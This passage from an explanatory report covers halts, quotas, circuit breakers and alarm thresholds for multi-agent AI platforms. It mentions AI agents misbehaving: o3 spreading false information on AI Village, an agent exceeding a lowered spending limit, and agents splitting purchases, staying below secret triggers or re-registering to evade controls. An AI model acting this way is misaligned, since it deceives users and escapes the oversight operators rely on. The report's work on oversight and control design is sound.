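3. Add one control at a time and test it on every shock, a calm hour and true bad news. Continue each run well past the end of any halt, since delayed sales may return. If none of 50 runs crashes, the true crash rate could still be nearly 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a crash.

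4. Test combinations, including the protective rules that owners already use. Four controls that can each be on or off give 16 combinations. The stop-loss that bypassed the freeze is the kind of fault that this step can find.

5. Change the market. Halve the number of buyers, speed up the agents, let half of them escape the rule, and add a second venue where the rule does not apply.

6. Tell the agents about the rule and let them adapt over many rounds. In *ADAGE* (2025), one learning program set a transaction tax while the traders adapted to it, and volatility fell in most configurations. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) gives a reason to check what the agents do instead, because in its model a uniform fee can deter trend-followers but never leads them to make stabilising trades, while a rebate for market makers does.

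7. Repeat the final comparison on new seeds, as Lu and colleagues did, so that a threshold tuned to the first set gets no credit for luck. With a freeze at a 23-cent fall, count the shares that agents sell after the price has dropped 10 cents but before it reaches 23, and compare this with the same seeds without the freeze. If adapted agents sell much more in that range, the freeze is creating a magnet effect and its threshold or length needs to change.

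## Building dampers into AI agent platforms and protocols

Simulated traders cannot go elsewhere when a freeze starts, but agents on a real platform may use several services. They may also belong to many owners and be halfway through a purchase when someone stops them. Whether a market rule can work there depends on how much of a market's infrastructure the platform has.

Stop Logic relied heavily on the exchange's infrastructure. It monitored a single price shared by all E-mini traders. The exchange used its clock to sequence orders and time the five-second pause. It knew which participants had sent the orders and could refuse to match them. After the pause, an auction restarted trading at a single price.

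### Who is able to stop the agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when a company's own agents sort and answer IT requests. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents under no common authority. The table applies the five market conditions to these tiers.

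| Condition | One organisation | Shared rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common price or other measure | The organisation picks one | The rules have to define one | None |
| Shared clock | Its own servers | The platform's time stamps | Only within each service |
| Known participants | Yes, if it tracks copies of agents | Yes, if registration checks owners | No |
| Power to refuse actions | Yes | Only on the shared platform | Each service, for itself |
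| Orderly reopening | It can restart agents in stages | If the agreement covers it | Nobody can coordinate it |

A company can easily misjudge its tier. If customers send their own agents to a chat service the company built for people, the feedback loop now includes agents the company does not control. It can refuse their requests but can't stop them from trying elsewhere.

On the open internet, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared services such as tool registries. Reid and colleagues add that operators have no forum for acting together, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wide halt. Market-style halts therefore carry over well to the first tier and partly to the second. On the open internet, the realistic dampers are those a service can apply to its own traffic, such as rate limits and budgets.

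### Proposals for agent markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a network of agents could together develop abilities that no single agent has. They propose keeping the agents in a controlled market and watching for signs of this, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents. The operator would respond in steps. It might start by raising transaction costs or cutting the request limits of the most active agents, and in a severe case it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once analysts had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

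Charging message fees before imposing a full pause makes sense when the alarm may be wrong, because a mistaken fee does less harm than a mistaken pause. But fees may be a weak first step. They have the least effect in a crash, and an LLM agent may ignore them unless its instructions or budget account for them. A full pause can last too long, because the restart depends on analysts. If the platform halts by mistake twice a day and each investigation takes three hours, it is down for a quarter of the time.

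Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents for the harm they do to shared resources. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text duplicated existing entries. This charge is more precise than a flat message fee, but somebody has to estimate how useful each entry is.

Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, along with monitoring of the whole agent population that can trigger rate limits or pauses. In their example, a few sellers offer a similar service, such as insurance. When one seller cuts its price slightly, many shopping agents switch to it. The seller raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which then does the same.

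A mandatory delay could make the price swings in this example worse. Higher prices drive customers away from a crowded seller, so the loop is self-correcting, and prices swing because the correction comes late. Suppose switching closes a price gap at a rate of 20% per hour, with a lag of two hours. In the delay equation, kT is then 0.4, and prices overshoot slightly before settling. A mandatory six-hour delay raises the lag to eight hours and kT to 1.6, just above the stability limit of 1.57, so the swings grow. The agents could avoid this by checking prices again when the delay ends and cancelling the switch if the reason for it has gone. Delays work better for reinforcing loops, such as a rush to withdraw money.

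Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that aligning agents' goals with what people want may not be enough if the venue's rules reward bad behaviour. A continuous order book rewards speed, so agents that learn from results will learn to race. Batch auctions weaken that incentive, though they make price discovery less continuous.

Inverso and colleagues want designers to write a venue's rules as a formal model, so that they can prove some properties before anyone trades, such as that trades always respect the venue's priority rules. Unlike a simulation, which only samples what might happen, a proof covers every possible sequence of orders. But the researchers distinguish these properties from liquidity and stability, which also depend on how agents behave. An operator might therefore be able to prove that no agent can exceed its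 budget, but not that the market will never crash.

None of these three works reports a trial of its proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Saxena's simulations, where crashes were shallower when agents decided more slowly or an outside rule froze their orders. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence from higher fees to a full pause, or a halt shared by several platforms.

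### Limits in use in 2026

Request quotas are probably the most familiar limit. Companies that sell access to language models commonly cap how many requests and how much text a customer may send per minute, and reject the excess. These quotas protect the company's servers whether or not the requests form a loop. They can also cause a problem when several agents share one allowance. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a daily pool of credits. Each agent has a reason to use the service freely, so the pool runs out early and even agents that used little have to stop.

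Agents can now make payments too. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some cards from two banks, and Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. With Agent Pay, the merchant and the banks involved can see that an agent made the purchase instead of the cardholder. A bank could use that information to set a lower spending cap for agents, or to suspend their purchases without blocking the customer's own.

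A spending cap works only if the software checks it at the moment of payment. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

Organisations can also require a person to approve large purchases. As with a broker's size check, the threshold has to apply to a running total, or an agent could avoid it by splitting a large purchase into small ones. Approval can become a bottleneck, and overloaded reviewers tend to approve requests by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it.

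Suspension is the bluntest limit. The organisers of AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, banned OpenAI's o3 model after it spread false information for months. The ban applied only to that platform.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop* (2026) proposes a standard signal that a server can use to request that an agent stay out, slow down or halt mid-task. The signal works only if the agent complies. To be certain of stopping an agent, the operator still has to end its process or cancel its credentials.

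Individual agents often lack comparable protection. Wang and Saxena found that none of the academic trading designs they reviewed describes a limit or interrupt that works outside the language model. They recommend a separate fast path of preset safety actions, so that an agent doesn't start a new round of reasoning during a shock.

### Software circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker sits between an agent and a service it calls. Its states take their names from electrical circuits, which carry current when closed.

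- **Closed:** calls go through, and the code counts how many fail.
- **Open:** after too many failures, the code rejects every call immediately without contacting the service.
- **Half-open:** after a set wait, the code lets a few test calls through. If they succeed, it returns to closed. If they fail, it opens again.

A software circuit breaker might open when 10 of the last 20 calls to a service have failed, block further calls for 30 seconds, and then let one through as a test. This can break a reinforcing loop. Suppose each failed call makes an agent try twice more. While the service is down, the gain is 2, so 100 failed calls lead to 200 more, then 400. Once the circuit breaker opens, it blocks these retries, which gives the service a chance to recover.

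If 1,000 agents each have their own software circuit breaker and all the breakers open together, the service will receive 1,000 test calls 30 seconds later. Random waits can spread these calls out, or the agents can share one breaker so that a single test call is enough for all of them. Neither approach detects a loop in which two agents keep sending each other valid messages, because no call fails, so hop limits and turn caps are still necessary.

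### A halt ordered by the operator

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models after a security incident. The company decided on the pause itself, rather than it being triggered by an automatic threshold. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October.

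OpenAI's pause in training lasted until repairs were made, rather than for a fixed period. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used teams of AI agents to test its defences and fixed the flaws they found. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the most capable models will now train without internet access until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate.

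OpenAI could impose such a broad halt because it ran all the systems involved and needed no one else's consent. The pause was meant to improve containment, not to calm a feedback loop, so it is weak evidence about damping and more useful as an example of reopening with narrower permissions. Outsiders also had limited means of checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year and said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those.

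### How often a message alarm goes off by mistake

An automatic halt needs a threshold, and a natural choice is an unusually high number of messages. Suppose a platform has 1,000 agents. Each sends an average of 10 messages a minute, with a standard deviation of 5. The platform checks the total every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If the totals follow a normal distribution, false halts occur this often:

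| Threshold above the average | Chance at each check | False halts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.135% | About two a day |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.0032% | One every three weeks |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.000029% | One every six or seven years |

Five standard deviations looks like an easy choice. If the agents act independently, the total has a standard deviation of 5 × √1,000 ≈ 158, so the threshold is about 10,790 messages. But a correlation of only 0.01 between any two agents multiplies the standard deviation by

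√(1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3,

which raises it to about 524. The same threshold is now only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the total exceeds it about 95 times a day instead of once every few years.

The operator can avoid this mistake by measuring the standard deviation of the actual totals, which already includes the correlation. The five-deviation threshold then moves to about 12,620. But a product launch that makes every agent send three extra messages in the same minute still raises the total to 13,000. Such a total would be almost impossible under a normal distribution, but shared events may cause one every week. It is safer to set the threshold from months of records and to compare each minute with the same time on other days.

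Requiring two high readings in a row also reduces false halts. At three standard deviations, it would cut them from two a day to about one a year if successive minutes were independent. They rarely are, so the real improvement will be smaller. Waiting for the second reading also delays the halt by a minute, so a flood that doubles every minute will be twice as large when the halt begins.

A platform cannot tell a busy hour from a loop by counting messages alone. If every message carries the identifier of the one that caused it, the platform can measure the gain, which is the average number of new messages that each message causes. A product launch might produce 13,000 messages with a gain of 0.3, and that traffic will die down on its own. A loop with 4,000 messages and a gain of 1.2 is more dangerous because it reaches about 10,000 after five rounds. A platform could decide when to apply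 damping mainly by the gain, and keep a high message limit to protect its servers.

### What can go wrong during and after a halt

Platforms that want to halt together need an agreed measure, but agents have no equivalent of a share price. One platform may count a request with five tool calls as one action, while another counts it as six. The shared rules have to define the unit, and each platform has to report it the same way.

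A halt can also leave tasks half done. If an agent has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel, stopping it may be worse than letting it finish. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking every subtask an agent has passed on, so that an interruption reaches all of them, and preparing a procedure for resuming safely. Within one organisation, agents can save their state and return to it, but once a purchase involves another organisation, the buyer can't reverse it alone. A cooling-off period before transactions become final would leave time to cancel. The platform could also block new tasks first and give those under way a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point.

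The restart can cause a second flood. If the 1,000 agents stop for ten minutes but keep preparing messages, they will have 100,000 waiting, and releasing them all at once would reach almost eight times the 12,620 threshold. The platform could instead let new messages through first and add old ones only until the minute's total reaches 12,000. It would then release about 2,000 old messages a minute and clear the backlog in about 50 minutes. As with delayed retries, agents should first check which messages they still need. The platform can also use the half-open state, restarting 5% of the agents before the rest. Wang and Saxena recommend hysteresis, which means ending the restriction at a lower level than the one that started it. For instance, a halt that begins at 12,620 messages might end only when demand drops below 11,000, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off.

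Agents may respond to a halt by moving to another platform, which the operator can check for with the displacement tests described earlier. They may also return under new names. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. With a quota of 20 messages a minute per agent, the average owner could send 1,760 messages a minute. A quota per owner would prevent this, but only if the platform verifies owners' identities, and checks that stop people from registering twice are hard to scale.

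Someone who benefits from a halt may trigger it on purpose. On the example platform, an attacker needs to send about 2,620 extra messages in a minute, which 131 fake agents could do at 20 each. The platform could count at most 100 messages per owner towards the trigger, so that no single owner could cause a halt alone. A separate limit could contain a flood of messages from one owner.

Reid et al. and Tomašev et al. both recommend keeping trigger levels secret so that agents can't stay just below them. Secrecy also makes it harder to trigger a halt deliberately, but it prevents users from checking whether the operator follows its own rules. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the platform measures and what happens in a halt, and to give the exact trigger levels to an independent auditor.

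### Cost and control

These controls cost money and slow agents down. With the halt threshold set at three standard deviations, two false ten-minute halts would stop the example platform for 1.4% of the day. The benefit may also be small for now, because the companies Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. An operator with one agent and a few tools probably doesn't need a population-wide halt.

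But Reid and colleagues expect shared controls to be much harder to add if operators wait until large agent populations depend on a platform. Some preparation takes little effort, such as recording which message caused which. Operators also can't rely on owners to restrain their own agents, since an owner who does so may lose business to competitors who don't. A rule that the platform applies to everyone removes that disadvantage, though platforms with strict rules may lose customers to those without them.

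The objection about control is harder to answer, because a company that can halt every agent on its platform can also halt a competitor's agents or exempt its own. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful interests could capture the central machinery, and they suggest several independent overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene. Applying the same triggers to the platform's own agents and publishing a record of every halt would also help. These measures make abuse easier to detect, but a dominant platform could still write rules that suit itself. This is a good reason to keep most halts narrow and to require outside approval for any that last longer than a set time.

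### A design sequence

| Step | Who acts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent owner | List the agents, the tools they can use and any outside agents they may meet, then identify the tier |
| 2 | Platform operator | Verify owners, and attach an owner, a task identifier and a hop count to every message |
| 3 | Agent owner | Set a budget for each task and an approval threshold based on running totals |
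| 4 | Platform operator | Set quotas per owner, and add software circuit breakers to calls that can fail |
| 5 | All organisations under the shared rules | Agree on the measure, the scope of a halt, who may order one and who pays for unfinished transactions |
| 6 | Platform operator | Run the trigger for several weeks without stopping anything, and count the false alarms |
| 7 | Platform operator and agent owners | Rehearse a halt and a staged restart with real backlogs and half-finished tasks |
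| 8 | Independent auditor | Check the secret thresholds and the record of halts, including those that affected the platform's own agents |
| 9 | Governments and standards bodies | Settle the legal protection for joint halts and create a way for platforms to warn one another |

A company that runs all its own agents can skip steps 5 and 9. A service on the open internet can start with its own quotas and software circuit breakers, but it can't carry out step 5 alone. Until step 9 is complete, it may also have no reliable way to learn that another platform has halted.
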